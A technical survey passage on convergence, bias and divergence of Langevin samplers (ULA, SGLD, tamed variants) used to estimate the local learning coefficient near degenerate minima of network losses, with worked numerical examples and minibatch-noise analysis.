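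Network losses are generally not convex near a degenerate minimum, because their valleys curve. The excess loss ½(w1w2 − 1)², which has two weights, is an example. At points with w1 = w2 = t, its Hessian has eigenvalues 3t² − 1 and 1 − t², which are 2 and 0 on the valley floor at t = 1. Just outside the hyperbola w1w2 = 1, the second eigenvalue is negative, and multiplying by nβ makes it large in magnitude. With a million data points, w1w2 typically differs from 1 by about 0.0037 in a posterior sample, and on the outer side the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian of U is then about −268 for γ = 1. Since 1 − t² has no lower limit, no finite γ makes U convex everywhere. The theorems that assume strong log-concavity therefore do not cover even this two-weight network.

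### Log-Sobolev and Poincaré inequalities

Convexity is sufficient for fast convergence but not necessary. Two weaker conditions are the log-Sobolev and Poincaré inequalities. A log-Sobolev inequality with constant C_LS requires KL(μ‖π) ≤ (C_LS/2) FI(μ‖π) for every μ, where KL(μ‖π) = E_μ[log(μ/π)] is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and FI(μ‖π) = E_μ[|∇log(μ/π)|²] is the relative Fisher information. Along the Langevin diffusion the KL divergence falls at the rate ½FI, so the inequality makes it decay at least as fast as exp(−t/C_LS). A Poincaré inequality with constant C_P requires Var_π(f) ≤ C_P E_π[|∇f|²] for every smooth function f. The log-Sobolev inequality implies the Poincaré inequality with the same constant, but the converse is false. *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error* (2026) reviews the known results that π satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality when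 U is strongly convex and a Poincaré inequality when U is convex.

Vempala and Wibisono showed that a log-Sobolev inequality and the bound M suffice for ULA. Their proof has the same structure as Dalalyan's. One step multiplies the KL divergence by at most exp(−ε/(2C_LS)) and adds at most 1.5ε²dM². For ε ≤ 1/(2C_LS M²), this adds up to

KL(μ_k‖π) ≤ exp(−εk/(2C_LS)) KL(μ_0‖π) + 4C_LS dM²ε.

They point out that the bias term is not tight, since the KL bias for a normal target is of order ε², not ε. The limit on ε matters more here, because in the two-direction example, where C_LS = 1, the theorem applies only below ε ≈ 10⁻¹⁰. Lau and colleagues used step sizes 200 to 5,000 times larger than this for deep linear networks.

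The theorem no longer excludes curved valleys, because a log-Sobolev inequality still holds after any bounded change to U. But a change with range R can multiply the constant by as much as e^R, and U contains the loss multiplied by nβ. With a million data points, a non-convex feature of height 0.01 in the loss can therefore multiply the constant by up to e^724. A later section examines how large the constants actually are in flat valleys.

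The constants also affect the random error of an estimate. An LLC estimate is an average over correlated iterates, and *On sample complexity for covariance estimation via the unadjusted Langevin algorithm* (2026) proves a log-Sobolev inequality for the joint distribution of successive ULA iterates. When the chain contracts at rate a, the constant is 4/(a²ε), and a normal target attains it. This constant grows without bound as a tends to zero.

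*Analysis of Langevin Monte Carlo from Poincaré to Log-Sobolev* (Chewi, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2021) gave the first guarantee for ULA that assumes only a Poincaré inequality and smoothness. It measures error in Rényi divergence, which equals KL at order q = 1 and becomes stricter as q rises. At order 2, the divergence is log(1 + χ²), where χ² = E_π[(μ/π − 1)²]. Under a log-Sobolev inequality, the bias is at most a multiple of qC_LS dM²ε, up to logarithmic factors. Under a Poincaré inequality, reaching an error δ takes of order d³C_P²M²/δ steps, with a step size of order δ/(d²C_PM²). If U is convex, the number of steps falls to order d²C_P²M²/δ.

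The extra powers of d come from the start of the run. A Poincaré inequality guarantees only a linear decrease while the divergence is above 1, and exponential decay after that. The starting divergence is typically of order d, so the first phase is long, and discretization error builds up during it. The guarantee for convex U, unlike the log-Sobolev one, also gets worse if the chain runs for too long.

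Chewi and colleagues also study intermediate inequalities for densities that fall off like exp(−|w|^p), with p between 1 and 2. These inequalities matter less for LLC estimation because the Gaussian term already makes π fall off at least as fast as a normal density.

### Guarantees without such an inequality

Balasubramanian, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Non-Log-Concave Sampling*, assume only the bound M. They consider the distribution μ̄ that results from averaging μ_t over the run, with the steps joined into a continuous path, and prove for ε < 1/(3M) that

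FI(μ̄‖π) ≤ 4KL(μ_0‖π)/(εk) + 4M²dε.

With the best choice of ε, reaching a Fisher information of δ takes on the order of M²d²/δ² steps. The averaging suits LLC estimation, which also averages over a run.

The weakness is that relative Fisher information can be tiny even when two distributions differ substantially. In their example, the target is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with unit variance, centred at −c and +c. A mixture of the same components with weights 3/4 and 1/4 has a relative Fisher information of at most 4c² exp(−c²/2) with respect to the target. For c = 10 this is below 10⁻¹⁹, although the total variation distance is about 1/4. Fisher information compares the slopes of the log-densities, which nearly agree except in the gap between the components, where there is almost no mass.

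Wrong weights would bias the LLC estimate if the regions had different mean losses. For example, if two regions contributed 10 and 20, and the chain weighted them 3/4 and 1/4 instead of equally, the estimate would be 12.5 instead of 15. A chain that stays in the region around w* can also have a tiny Fisher information relative to π. Staying there may be what a local measurement needs, but such a chain does not sample from π.

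Near a degenerate minimum, the bound is weak even within a single region. Shifting a normal distribution by one standard deviation in a direction with curvature A gives a Fisher information of A. In the two-direction example at ε = 10⁻⁶, the term 4M²dε is about 42,000, and the other term is about 580 after 50,000 steps. Counting starts from the first step because a single starting point has infinite KL divergence. The bound excludes a shift of one standard deviation in the sharp direction, where A is 72,400, but allows a shift of 200 standard deviations in the flat direction, where A = 1.

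If π also satisfies a Poincaré inequality, the squared total variation distance is at most 4C_P times the Fisher information, so a small Fisher information rules out wrong weights when C_P is moderate. *Utilising the CLT Structure in Stochastic Gradient based Sampling* (Das, Nagaraj and Raj, 2023) extends the log-Sobolev, Poincaré and Fisher information results to SGLD.

| Assumption besides M | Distance | Bound, or steps for error δ | Near a degenerate minimum |
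|---|---|---|---|
| Strong log-concavity | W₂ | Bias 1.29(M/a)√(εd) (Dalalyan); 3ε√(κMd) (Pedrotti and Whalley) | Needs γ even if the loss is convex; fails in curved valleys |
| Log-Sobolev | KL | Bias 4C_LS dM²ε (Vempala and Wibisono) | Can hold in curved valleys, but C_LS may be enormous |
| Poincaré | Rényi | d³C_P²M²/δ steps (Chewi and colleagues) | Holds for every convex U, with more steps in high dimension |
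| None | FI of the averaged distribution | 4KL(μ_0‖π)/(εk) + 4M²dε (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | Allows wrong weights and large errors in flat directions |

### From closeness in distribution to the mean loss

The LLC estimator uses the mean of nβL_n, which is unbounded, so this mean can be inaccurate even when the sampled distribution is close to the target. In particular, a bound on the total variation distance does not bound the error in the mean. For example, moving 0.0001 of the probability to a region with an excess loss of 1 changes the total variation distance by at most 0.0001, but with a million data points it changes the estimate of λ by 7.2.

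Closeness in total variation is not necessary for an accurate estimate of λ either. With a million directions of curvature h = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the total variation distance between π_ε and π is almost exactly 1, because the slight inflation of each squared coordinate adds up to a clear difference in their sum. But the estimate of λ is off by only 1.8%.

A KL bound is more useful, but it must be combined with information about how often π produces large losses. In the ideal calculation that gave E[s] = λ/(nβ), the quantity nβs follows a gamma distribution with mean and variance λ. Then a KL divergence of δ limits the error in λ to about √(2λδ) when δ is small next to λ. For λ = 100 and δ = 0.01, this is 1.4. In the example with a million directions, the KL divergence is 84 and λ is 500,000, and the formula gives the correct error of 1.8%. For a real network, nobody knows the distribution of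 the loss under π in advance, so the KL divergence alone does not determine the error.

The Rényi bounds of Chewi and colleagues require less. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the mean of nβL_n is at most the square root of the product of χ² and the variance of nβL_n under π. This form of guarantee is therefore the most convenient for LLC estimation when χ² is small. In high dimension, for example with a million directions, χ² can be extremely large even though the relative error in λ is small.

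Dalalyan prefers W₂ to total variation because it directly controls the error in the mean of w. W₂ also controls the error in the mean of a loss with bounded curvature, which is at most G·W₂ + MW₂²/2, where G is the root mean square of nβ|∇L_n| under π. In the two-direction example, combining this inequality with Pedrotti and Whalley's bound limits the error in λ to about 3,500, while the true λ is 0.5 and the true error is 0.009. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 this way requires ε below 6×10⁻¹⁰, about 8,500 times smaller than necessary.

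Dalalyan's 2014 paper bounds the mean of U directly. For a chain started at the minimum, the mean excess of U is at most κd. In this example, that bound is about 145,000, while the correct value of the mean excess is 1.

A calculation that avoids distances altogether gives a much better idea of the size of the bias. At equilibrium, a ULA step leaves the mean of |w − w*|² unchanged. Writing out the update and taking the average gives

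E[(w − w*)·∇U] = d + (ε/4) E[|∇U|²].

Under π itself, the left side is exactly d, so the last term is the effect of the step size. The same identity holds for each coordinate separately. Suppose that w* = 0, that the loss is a sum of terms c_i w_i^(2k_i), and that γ is negligible. Then w_i ∂_iU is 2k_i times the i-th term of U, and the estimate is

λ̂ = Σ_i (1/(2k_i)) × (1 + (ε/4) E[(∂_iU)²]).

The true coefficient is Σ_i 1/(2k_i), so the step size always biases the estimate upward. For small ε, the relative error in each direction is about ε/4 times the average curvature of U in that direction. For a quadratic direction with h = 1, this gives the 1.8% error found earlier. For a quartic direction with loss w⁴, the average curvature under π is only about 1,090, and the error is 0.03%. A purely quartic chain has no stationary distribution, so the formula describes its behavior during the very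 long time before it escapes. In a loss of this kind, nearly all of the step-size bias comes from the sharp directions rather than the degenerate ones.

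## When the chain diverges: gradients that grow faster than linearly

The step-size bounds in the last section assume that the curvature of U stays below a constant M throughout parameter space. The squared-error loss of a network with two or more layers breaks this assumption, because multiplying weights together makes the gradient grow faster than the distance from the minimum. ULA can then overshoot the minimum by more at every step until the parameters overflow, a failure that a bias formula does not describe. SGLD has the same weakness, as *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026) points out, since SGLD with full gradients is ULA.

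Without its noise, a ULA step moves the chain from w to w − (ε/2)∇U(w). If the minimum is at the origin, the step ends farther from it than it began whenever |∇U(w)| exceeds 4|w|/ε. For a quadratic loss, this is the earlier condition εA > 4. That condition does not depend on distance, so a small enough ε makes the chain stable everywhere. If the gradient grows faster than linearly, the condition holds beyond some distance for every ε, and a smaller step only increases that distance.

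The Langevin diffusion doesn't diverge in this way, because a stronger inward pull brings it back sooner. The Gaussian term of the localized posterior doesn't prevent ULA from diverging, since it adds to the inward pull that causes the overshoot.

### What the divergence theorems prove

Roberts and Tweedie (1996), in *Exponential convergence of Langevin distributions and their discrete approximations*, found that the convergence of ULA depends on how fast the density falls far from its centre. For a density like exp(−|w|^p), the gradient of the log-density is of order |w|^(p−1), so ULA is unstable at every step size if p is above 2. They also found that the Metropolis-adjusted chain need not converge exponentially fast, because from a distant starting point it can reject nearly every proposal and hardly move. It cannot diverge, however, because it rejects proposals with an enormous loss.

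Mattingly, Stuart and Higham (2002), in *Ergodicity For SDEs and Approximations*, worked out one case in full, the diffusion dx = −x³dt + dW. It converges exponentially fast to its stationary distribution. For its discretization with time step Δt they proved two things:

- If the mean square of the starting point is at least 2/Δt, the mean square of the chain tends to infinity.
- From any starting point and for any Δt, there is a positive probability that |X_n| is at least 2^n/√Δt at every step n ≥ 1.

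The proof of the second statement also indicates how small this probability can be. The first noise increment has to move the chain past 2/√Δt. From there the drift multiplies the position by a factor of −3 or below, so the distance from the origin at least doubles at every step unless a later increment is exceptionally large. For a chain that starts near the origin, the proof uses a first increment of at least 12/√Δt, which is 12/Δt standard deviations, or 1,200 standard deviations at Δt = 0.01. The chain can also diverge by less extreme routes, but one route is enough to prove the theorem.

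Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009), in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, instead fixed the end time T, divided it into N steps and let N grow, so that the step size goes to zero. Their theorem is for one dimension and, when the noise is constant as in the Langevin diffusion, requires the drift to grow at least like |x|^p for some p > 1. It does not cover a drift of x log|x|, although this also grows faster than linearly. Under this condition, if the true solution has a finite moment of a given order, the same moment of the discretized chain at time T tends to infinity as N grows.

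This happens even though almost every path converges to the true solution. For each N, the endpoint is at least 2^(α^(N−1)) with probability at least c^(−N^c), where α > 1 and c > 1 are constants. Such endpoints become extremely rare as N grows, but the lower bound on their size grows doubly exponentially, so the product of the two bounds tends to infinity.

Hitchcock and Hoogland summarize this theorem as saying that ULA diverges if ∇log π grows any faster than linearly. That is stronger than what Hutzenthaler and colleagues proved, because their theorem is restricted to one dimension and polynomial growth. The summary also omits that the moments diverge while the paths converge.

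In practice, an average over a finite number of runs will normally contain none of the rare events. *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients* (2009) proves that such averages converge to the right value when the number of runs grows suitably with the number of steps. One of its conditions is that the drift is one-sided Lipschitz, which for a Langevin diffusion means that the eigenvalues of the Hessian of U have a lower bound. The loss w⁴ meets this condition, but the two-weight loss ½(w1w2 − 1)² from the last section does not.

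Hutzenthaler and colleagues also ran simulations with a cubic drift and noise proportional to x, each averaging x² over 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps. At low noise all ten simulations gave finite numbers, and at the highest noise level all ten returned "not a number". Near the edge of instability, even a finite result can be badly wrong. At the second-highest noise level, five simulations failed and the other five gave values between 0.51 and 0.55, while the true value was 1.54.

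### The loss of a deep linear network

Hitchcock and Hoogland show that these results are relevant to the networks used to test LLC estimation. For an N-layer linear network on a regression task, they prove that, with probability one, the training loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. Each entry of the product W_N···W_1 is a sum of products of N weights, and squaring the error doubles the degree. The leading terms could cancel only if the random inputs satisfied an algebraic equation, which has probability zero when the inputs have a density.

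Two assumptions of the standard SGLD theorems therefore fail for every N above 1. The first is that ∇log π is Lipschitz, which for a polynomial requires degree at most 2. The second is that there is a Lyapunov function, a function V ≥ 1 that measures how far out the chain is, with bounded second derivatives and

|∇V(w)|² + |∇log π(w)|² ≤ C·V(w)

for some constant C. A function with bounded second derivatives grows at most quadratically, so this inequality allows ∇log π to grow at most linearly. The gradient of the network's loss has degree 2N − 1. The largest class of networks in their benchmark has up to 40 layers, and so a loss of degree up to 80.

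The lemma shows that the guarantees do not apply, but it does not prove that the chain diverges. A high-degree polynomial does not have to grow in every direction. For example, the loss w1²w2² is zero along both axes.

The case ½(w1w2 − 1)² shows that a network can even recover from an overshoot. Write r = w1w2 − 1 and S = w1² + w2². On the valley floor S is the curvature across the valley, so the chain starts to overshoot when εnβS exceeds 4. Leaving out the noise and the Gaussian term, and writing a = εnβ/2, one step changes S by

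ar²(aS − 4) − 4ar.

During an overshoot, r changes sign at each step, so the last term largely cancels over successive steps. The first term is negative as long as εnβS is below 8. A chain that drifts gradually past the first limit therefore tends to produce a burst of high losses and then return to a flatter part of the valley. The chain needs a large kick to get past the second limit, where the overshoot reinforces itself. With a million data points and ε = 10⁻⁶, the two limits are at S ≈ 55 and S ≈ 111, while the balanced minimum w1 = w2 = 1 has S = 2.

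### Degeneracy does not cause the divergence

The theorems depend on how the loss grows far from the minimum, whereas degeneracy is a property of the loss at the minimum, and a loss can have either property without the other. Hitchcock and Hoogland nevertheless present divergence as a consequence of degeneracy, arguing that the degenerate critical points of a deep linear network cause the gradient to grow faster than linearly away from them.

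The loss w⁴/(1 + w²) behaves like w⁴ near zero, so its minimum is degenerate and λ = 1/4. Far from zero it behaves like w², and its second derivative lies between 0 and 2.5 everywhere. With γ = 1 and a million data points, the localized posterior is strongly log-concave, and ULA converges for every ε below about 2.2×10⁻⁵. The loss w² + w⁴ has second derivative 2 at zero, so its minimum is non-degenerate and λ = 1/2, but its gradient grows like 4w³, so ULA has no stationary distribution at any step size.

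If a polynomial loss in one variable has a degenerate minimum, its gradient grows faster than linearly, because a polynomial whose quadratic term vanishes at the minimum has degree at least 4. This need not hold in two variables. For example, the loss w1² is degenerate in the plane but has a Lipschitz gradient, and linear regression with two identical inputs produces a loss of this kind.

In deep linear networks, fast-growing gradients and flat directions both come from multiplying layers. Multiplication raises the degree of the loss, and it creates flat directions because a change in one layer can cancel a change in another. ReLU networks also multiply their layers, so with squared error their gradients can grow just as fast.

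Whether the chain diverges also depends on the loss function. Suppose a classifier's score for one of two classes is w1w2x, and it is trained with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy grows only linearly in the score, so its gradient with respect to w1 is at most |w2x|, and the whole gradient grows at most linearly. If the labels are fair coin flips, the minima are the two axes, and their crossing is as degenerate as for w1²w2². Yet the localized posterior has the growth that the Lyapunov condition requires, and ULA has a stationary distribution for small enough ε. The Lipschitz condition still fails, because the curvature at w1 = 0 is proportional to w2². With three or more layers, the cross-entropy gradient again grows faster than linearly.

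### How long a quartic chain survives

The theorems say that a chain on L = w⁴ eventually diverges, but not when. Leave out the Gaussian term. The ULA step is then

w_{k+1} = w_k(1 − 2εnβw_k²) + √ε η_k.

The bracket falls below −1 once w² exceeds 1/(εnβ). At that threshold, the posterior density relative to its peak is exp(−nβw⁴) = exp(−1/(ε²nβ)). With a million data points, 1/(ε²nβ) is about 1,380 at ε = 10⁻⁴, 14 at ε = 10⁻³ and 1.5 at ε = 3×10⁻³.

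These exponents understate the risk that the chain diverges, because the chain can reach the threshold in fewer, larger moves than the diffusion. A single noise term can take it there from w = 0 if |η| exceeds 1/(ε√(nβ)). The exponent for that event is 1/(2ε²nβ), only half as large, and a few smaller noise terms in succession are even more likely to take it there. The table gives the probability that one step crosses the threshold. For the middle two rows, this probability is averaged over starting positions drawn from the posterior.

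| Step size ε | Exponent 1/(ε²nβ) | Chance of crossing per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,380 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | 55 | about 5×10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻³ | 14 | about 0.0016 |
| 3×10⁻³ | 1.5 | above 0.2 |

At a step size of ε = 5×10⁻⁴, the chain crosses about once in 200 million steps, so practically every run of 50,000 steps finishes. At ε = 10⁻³, it crosses about once in 600 steps, so practically no run of 50,000 steps finishes.

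The failure itself is also abrupt. From 1.5 times the threshold distance, the position overflows single-precision arithmetic after five steps. Until the crossing, nothing in the record of losses needs to look unusual. (A later section takes up failed runs as a warning signal.)

A chain that doesn't diverge can still give an inaccurate estimate of λ. The bias formula from the last section predicts an overestimate of about 3% at ε = 10⁻⁴ and about 14% at ε = 5×10⁻⁴, although divergence is extremely rare at both step sizes. If the loss also has a separate quadratic direction with h = 1, that direction becomes unstable at ε ≈ 5.5×10⁻⁵, well below the step sizes at which the quartic direction is likely to diverge.

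### The distribution before the escape

A chain of this kind has no stationary distribution, so we ask the last section's questions about a quasi-stationary distribution instead. Let D be a bounded region around w*. A distribution ν_ε on D is quasi-stationary if, when w_0 has distribution ν_ε, w_k also has distribution ν_ε given that the chain has not left D by step k. For ULA this distribution exists and is unique, because the Gaussian noise can carry the chain from any point of D to any other in a single step.

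A chain that starts from ν_ε leaves D with the same probability θ at every step, so it survives k steps with probability (1 − θ)^k. When θk is small, an experimenter can learn about ν_ε from a run but almost nothing about the eventual divergence. The bias calculations for the quartic loss describe ν_ε, the distribution of the chain while it remains in D.

The same amendment applies to the definition of the sampler's bias as the average estimate over all possible runs, minus λ_π. For a quartic loss and a fixed ε, the second moment of the chain tends to infinity with the number of steps, as Mattingly and colleagues proved for their example. Runs too rare to observe in practice then dominate the average. An average over only the runs that stay in D is finite and describes what people measure.

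It also makes an open question from Hitchcock and Hoogland more precise. They ask what determines the "effective support" of a chain, the region it samples in practice. To answer this for a given D, one would have to show that θ is small and that the chain approaches ν_ε within the run. The second part is harder in a degenerate landscape, where a chain can easily survive and still be far from equilibrium in the flat directions.

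### Repairs and what they cost

Taming is the repair with the most theory behind it. It divides the drift by a factor that depends on the step size and is close to 1 where the gradient is small. *The Tamed Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2017) uses

∇U / (1 + (ε/2)|∇U|)

in place of ∇U, in the notation used here. The drift can then never move the chain by more than 1 in a single step, however steep the loss is. As ε goes to zero the factor goes to 1, so the scheme still approximates the Langevin diffusion, and the paper bounds its distance from π in W₂ and in a weighted version of total variation.

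Taming adds bias, which can be large in high dimension because |∇U| grows with the number of parameters. In the earlier example, with a million directions, h = 1, a million data points and ε = 10⁻⁶, |∇U| is about 290,000 at equilibrium. Taming therefore weakens the drift by 13% everywhere, even where the chain was not at risk of diverging, and the overestimate of λ rises from 1.8% to about 16%. Minibatch noise makes the gradient larger still, which increases the bias.

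The same paper includes a second version of the method that tames each coordinate by its own partial derivative. In this example it would add only about 0.02%, which makes it far better suited to LLC estimation.

Early guarantees for tamed chains typically assumed a Lipschitz gradient or strong convexity, according to *Non-asymptotic convergence bounds for modified tamed unadjusted Langevin algorithm in non-convex setting* (2022). Later papers weaken these assumptions. *Tamed Langevin sampling under weaker conditions* (2024) proposes two schemes for targets that have fast-growing gradients and satisfy a Poincaré inequality. One of the two does not also require a convexity condition. The paper also describes a scheme by Lytras and Sabanis that reaches a KL error of δ in about 1/δ steps, up to logarithmic factors. That scheme assumes a log-Sobolev inequality and dissipativity, meaning that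 w·∇U(w) ≥ a|w|² − b for some constants a > 0 and b. *kTULA* (2025) improves the KL bounds for tamed chains.

Deep linear networks satisfy these assumptions much more readily than the older ones. If an N-layer network has output f and target y, then w·∇f = Nf, so with squared error w·∇L_n is the average of 2N f·(f − y), which is at least −N/2 times the average of |y|². Adding the Gaussian term therefore makes the localized posterior dissipative at any depth, and dissipativity implies a Poincaré inequality. The growth of the gradient is then no longer the obstacle, but the size of the Poincaré constant may well be, since taming does not speed up a slow diffusion.

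Sabanis and Zhang's higher-order Langevin algorithm, which Hitchcock and Hoogland list among the repairs, also allows gradients that are only locally Lipschitz. Other modifications act on the step or on the run:

- Adaptive schemes shorten the step where the gradient is steep. Hutzenthaler and colleagues cite a convergence proof by Lamba, Mattingly and Stuart. The chain then takes more steps in steep regions, so an average over steps has to weight each one by its length, or it will be biased toward high losses.
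- Implicit schemes evaluate the gradient at the end of the step instead of the beginning. Mattingly and colleagues prove that suitable versions keep the convergence of the diffusion. Every step requires solving a system of equations as large as the parameter vector, which is impractical for a network.
- Milstein and Tretyakov discard every trajectory that leaves a large sphere, and Hutzenthaler and colleagues report that this restores convergence of the averages. Dropping failed chains from an LLC estimate is a rough version of the same idea. It is harmless when failures are rare, and misleading when the surviving runs are an unusual minority.

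### Why a bounded parameter space is not the explanation

Projection returns the chain to a chosen set whenever a step leaves it. Every smooth loss has bounded curvature on a closed and bounded set, so M is finite and the usual kinds of theorems are available again. *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* mentions an analysis by Yang and Wang of a projected chain whose target satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality.

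Hitchcock and Hoogland expect that similar results may hold for compact parameter spaces, but note that this would not explain their own experiments, because their chains have no boundary. This objection can sometimes be answered easily, as in the quartic example at ε = 10⁻⁴. There, the posterior probability of |w| > 0.2 is below e^(−115), and the curvature where |w| ≤ 0.2 is low enough for the step to be stable. A projection at |w| = 0.2 would never act during a practical run, so the projected and unprojected chains would produce the same samples, and a theorem about one would apply to the other.

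For a network, the number of dimensions makes the same argument impractical. In d flat directions, a chain travels a distance of about √(εkd). With 10 million flat directions and εk = 0.001, the simulated time of the longest-chain runs of Lau and colleagues, that distance is 100, so a ball large enough to hold the chain has a radius of at least 100. The chain moves only slightly in each coordinate, but the ball also contains points where a few weights have moved by about 100 each. For a loss of degree 2N, the curvature at those points can be of order 100^(2N−2). The chain never visits them, but they determine the constant M for the whole ball, which would require a step size far smaller than any in use.

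A useful theorem would need a region shaped like the part of parameter space that the chain occupies, and a bound on the probability that the chain leaves the region within k steps. The region's shape keeps M moderate, and the bound lets the result carry over to a chain without a boundary. The divergence theorems don't rule out such a result, because they all allow escape to be extremely rare.

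## Minibatch gradient noise

The step-size results in the last two sections mostly concern chains that use the full-data gradient. SGLD instead estimates the gradient from a batch of b data points. The estimate is unbiased, since its average over all possible batches is the full gradient. The samples are still biased, because the stationary distribution depends on the variance of each step as well as its mean.

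### Added temperature

Let C(w) be the covariance matrix, at w, of the loss gradient from a single data point. Given the current position w, an SGLD step has the noise covariance

ε [ I + ε(nβ)²C(w)/(4b) ].

The identity matrix I represents the injected noise, which is the only noise the drift balances. If minibatching multiplied the noise variance by the same factor T in every direction and at every point, the chain would behave like a Langevin diffusion at a higher temperature and sample from a density proportional to π^(1/T). If the Gaussian term were also negligible, the estimate would be Tλ instead of λ, and dividing by T would correct it.

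Real minibatch gradient noise varies by direction. In the quadratic example with a million data points, ε = 10⁻⁶ and b = 500, T is 3.6 in the sharp direction and 1.0003 in the soft one, so dividing by a single number cannot correct both.

The equilibrium identity used earlier for the step-size bias extends to this case. At equilibrium a step leaves the mean of |w − w*|² unchanged, which now gives

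E[(w − w*)·∇U] = d + (ε/4) E[|∇U|²] + (ε(nβ)²/(4b)) E[tr C(w)],

where tr C is the sum of the gradient variances over all coordinates. For a loss that is a sum of terms c_i w_i^(2k_i), with w* = 0 and γ negligible, the estimate is

λ̂ = Σ_i (1/(2k_i)) × (1 + (ε/4) E[(∂_iU)²] + (ε(nβ)²/(4b)) E[C_ii(w)]).

The averages are over the positions the chain visits. Minibatch noise therefore always raises this estimate, by an amount that depends on the gradient variance in each direction at those positions.

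### Decreasing and constant steps

Letting the step size fall to zero removes the bias. *Consistency and Fluctuations for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Teh, Thiery and Vollmer, 2016) proves this for averages that weight each sample by its step size. It also shows that the error shrinks fastest, like k^(−1/3), when the step size at step k is proportional to k^(−1/3).

A short calculation gives the same exponent. With step sizes ε_k proportional to k^(−a) and a below 1/2, the simulated time after k steps grows like k^(1−a). The random error falls like one over the square root of that time, or k^(−(1−a)/2), and the bias falls like k^(−a). The two fall at the same rate when a = (1 − a)/2, so a = 1/3.

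At this rate, reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times for a chain with a Metropolis correction. The best schedule also violates Welling and Teh's condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum. Meeting that condition requires a > 1/2, and the error then falls no faster than about k^(−1/4). The theorem assumes a kind of Lyapunov function that deep linear networks lack, so it does not cover the networks on which researchers have tested LLC estimation.

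Vollmer and colleagues showed that a constant step size ε leaves a bias proportional to ε to leading order, and that part of this bias comes from the gradient variance. The random error is of order 1/√(εk) after k steps, so if the run length is known in advance, a constant ε proportional to k^(−1/3) gives the same k^(−1/3) convergence rate as decreasing step sizes. In practice, the constants for a network are unknown, and both calculations assume the chain has run long enough to mix.

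### Noise near a singular minimum

The quadratic example used a constant gradient variance. Near a degenerate minimum the variance changes with position, and a model with one weight shows how. Let y = w²x + ξ, where the input x and the label noise ξ are independent standard normal variables, and let the true weight be zero. The loss on one data point is ½(ξ − w²x)², and its gradient is

−2wxξ + 2w³x².

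The first term comes from the label noise and has mean zero and standard deviation 2|w|, so it vanishes linearly as w approaches the minimum. The whole gradient has mean 2w³ and variance 4w² + 8w⁶. The excess loss is w⁴/2, so λ = 1/4. The curvature, 6w², vanishes at the same rate as the noise variance.

With a million data points and L_n = L, the typical size of w under the posterior is 0.042. At that size, the noise in a batch gradient with b = 500 is about 25 times the mean gradient, but at ε = 10⁻⁶ it adds only 1.9% to the variance of the injected noise. The bias depends on the comparison with the injected noise, so the estimate is about 2% too high. At the same settings, the estimate for the quadratic direction with h = 1 is 3.7 times too high.

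In any model that can represent the true distribution, the gradient covariance C equals the Hessian at a true parameter, so a direction with zero curvature has zero gradient noise. Watanabe's condition of relatively finite variance extends this to a neighbourhood of the minimum. Suppose the excess loss along one coordinate w is of order w^(2k), and the loss difference on a single data point begins with a random multiple of w^j. The mean square of that difference is of order w^(2j), so the condition requires j ≥ k. The gradient variance is then at most of order w^(2k−2), the same order as the curvature.

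When the condition fails, noise can be strong where the loss is flattest. One example has independent standard normal inputs u and v, data y = v/2 + ξ, and the model wu + w²v. No value of w gives the right function, but the excess loss is again exactly w⁴/2 because the quadratic terms cancel. The gradient from one data point at w = 0 is −(v/2 + ξ)u, which has variance 1.25. At the same step size and batch size, the predicted estimate is 1.07 instead of 0.25. In a real dataset, the randomness of L_n would also shift this posterior by about twice its width, an error that no sampler can remove. Networks trained on real data generally cannot represent the true distribution exactly, so the reassuring result for w²x may not apply to them.

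Noise also varies along a valley. Let y = w1w2x + ξ, with zero as the true function, so that the minima form two crossing lines. The gradient variance is about w2² in the w1 direction and about w1² in the w2 direction. On the line w1 = 0 all the noise points across the valley, and it fades toward the crossing. With w2 held fixed, the estimate would be 1.84 at w2 = 1 and 0.51 at w2 = 0.1, although λ is 1/2 at both points. A change in the estimate between two checkpoints can therefore come from a change in gradient noise alone. (The noise can also make the chain drift along the valley, which a later section takes up.)

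### Correcting the injected noise

A batch gradient is an average over b data points, so by the central limit theorem its error is close to Gaussian. Das and colleagues use this to treat the error as extra diffusion. In their analysis, SGLD is approximately ULA with the enlarged noise covariance given above, so the theory of ULA applies with small changes.

For a smooth target that satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, reaching a KL divergence of δ takes on the order of d^1.5/δ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not grow with the length of the run. It assumes that the fourth moments of the chain stay bounded and that the gradient noise grows at most linearly with distance from the origin. The model w²x is not smooth in the required sense, and it also violates the noise assumption because its gradient noise contains a term that grows like |w|³.

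Das and colleagues use their analysis to propose a covariance correction. The algorithm estimates the covariance of the minibatch noise from a second random batch, then injects correspondingly less noise. Vollmer and colleagues had earlier proposed a modified SGLD on the same principle. In the sharp direction of the quadratic example at ε = 10⁻⁷, minibatch noise adds 26% to the injected variance. The correction from Das and colleagues uses a linear approximation to a matrix square root, so with an accurate covariance estimate it would reduce this excess to 1.7% but not eliminate it.

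However, covariance correction cannot inject a negative amount of noise. Above ε ≈ 3.8×10⁻⁷, minibatch noise alone has more variance than the target allows, and at ε = 10⁻⁶ it has 2.6 times as much. The correction can therefore improve results when the step size is already fairly good, but it cannot compensate for a step size that is too large.

### Control variates

The alternative is to reduce the batch noise itself. Brosse and colleagues analysed a control variate as a remedy for SGLD's tendency to behave like plain stochastic gradient descent on large datasets. The method replaces the minibatch gradient by

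∇L_n(w*) + (1/b) Σ_{i∈B_k} [∇ℓ_i(w) − ∇ℓ_i(w*)],

where w* is a fixed anchor. The average over batches is still ∇L_n(w). Near the anchor, the gradients of a data point at w and at w* are almost equal, so most of the noise cancels. For strongly convex problems, Brosse and colleagues proved that the accuracy is comparable to that of ULA with full gradients, at a cost that grows more slowly than the dataset.

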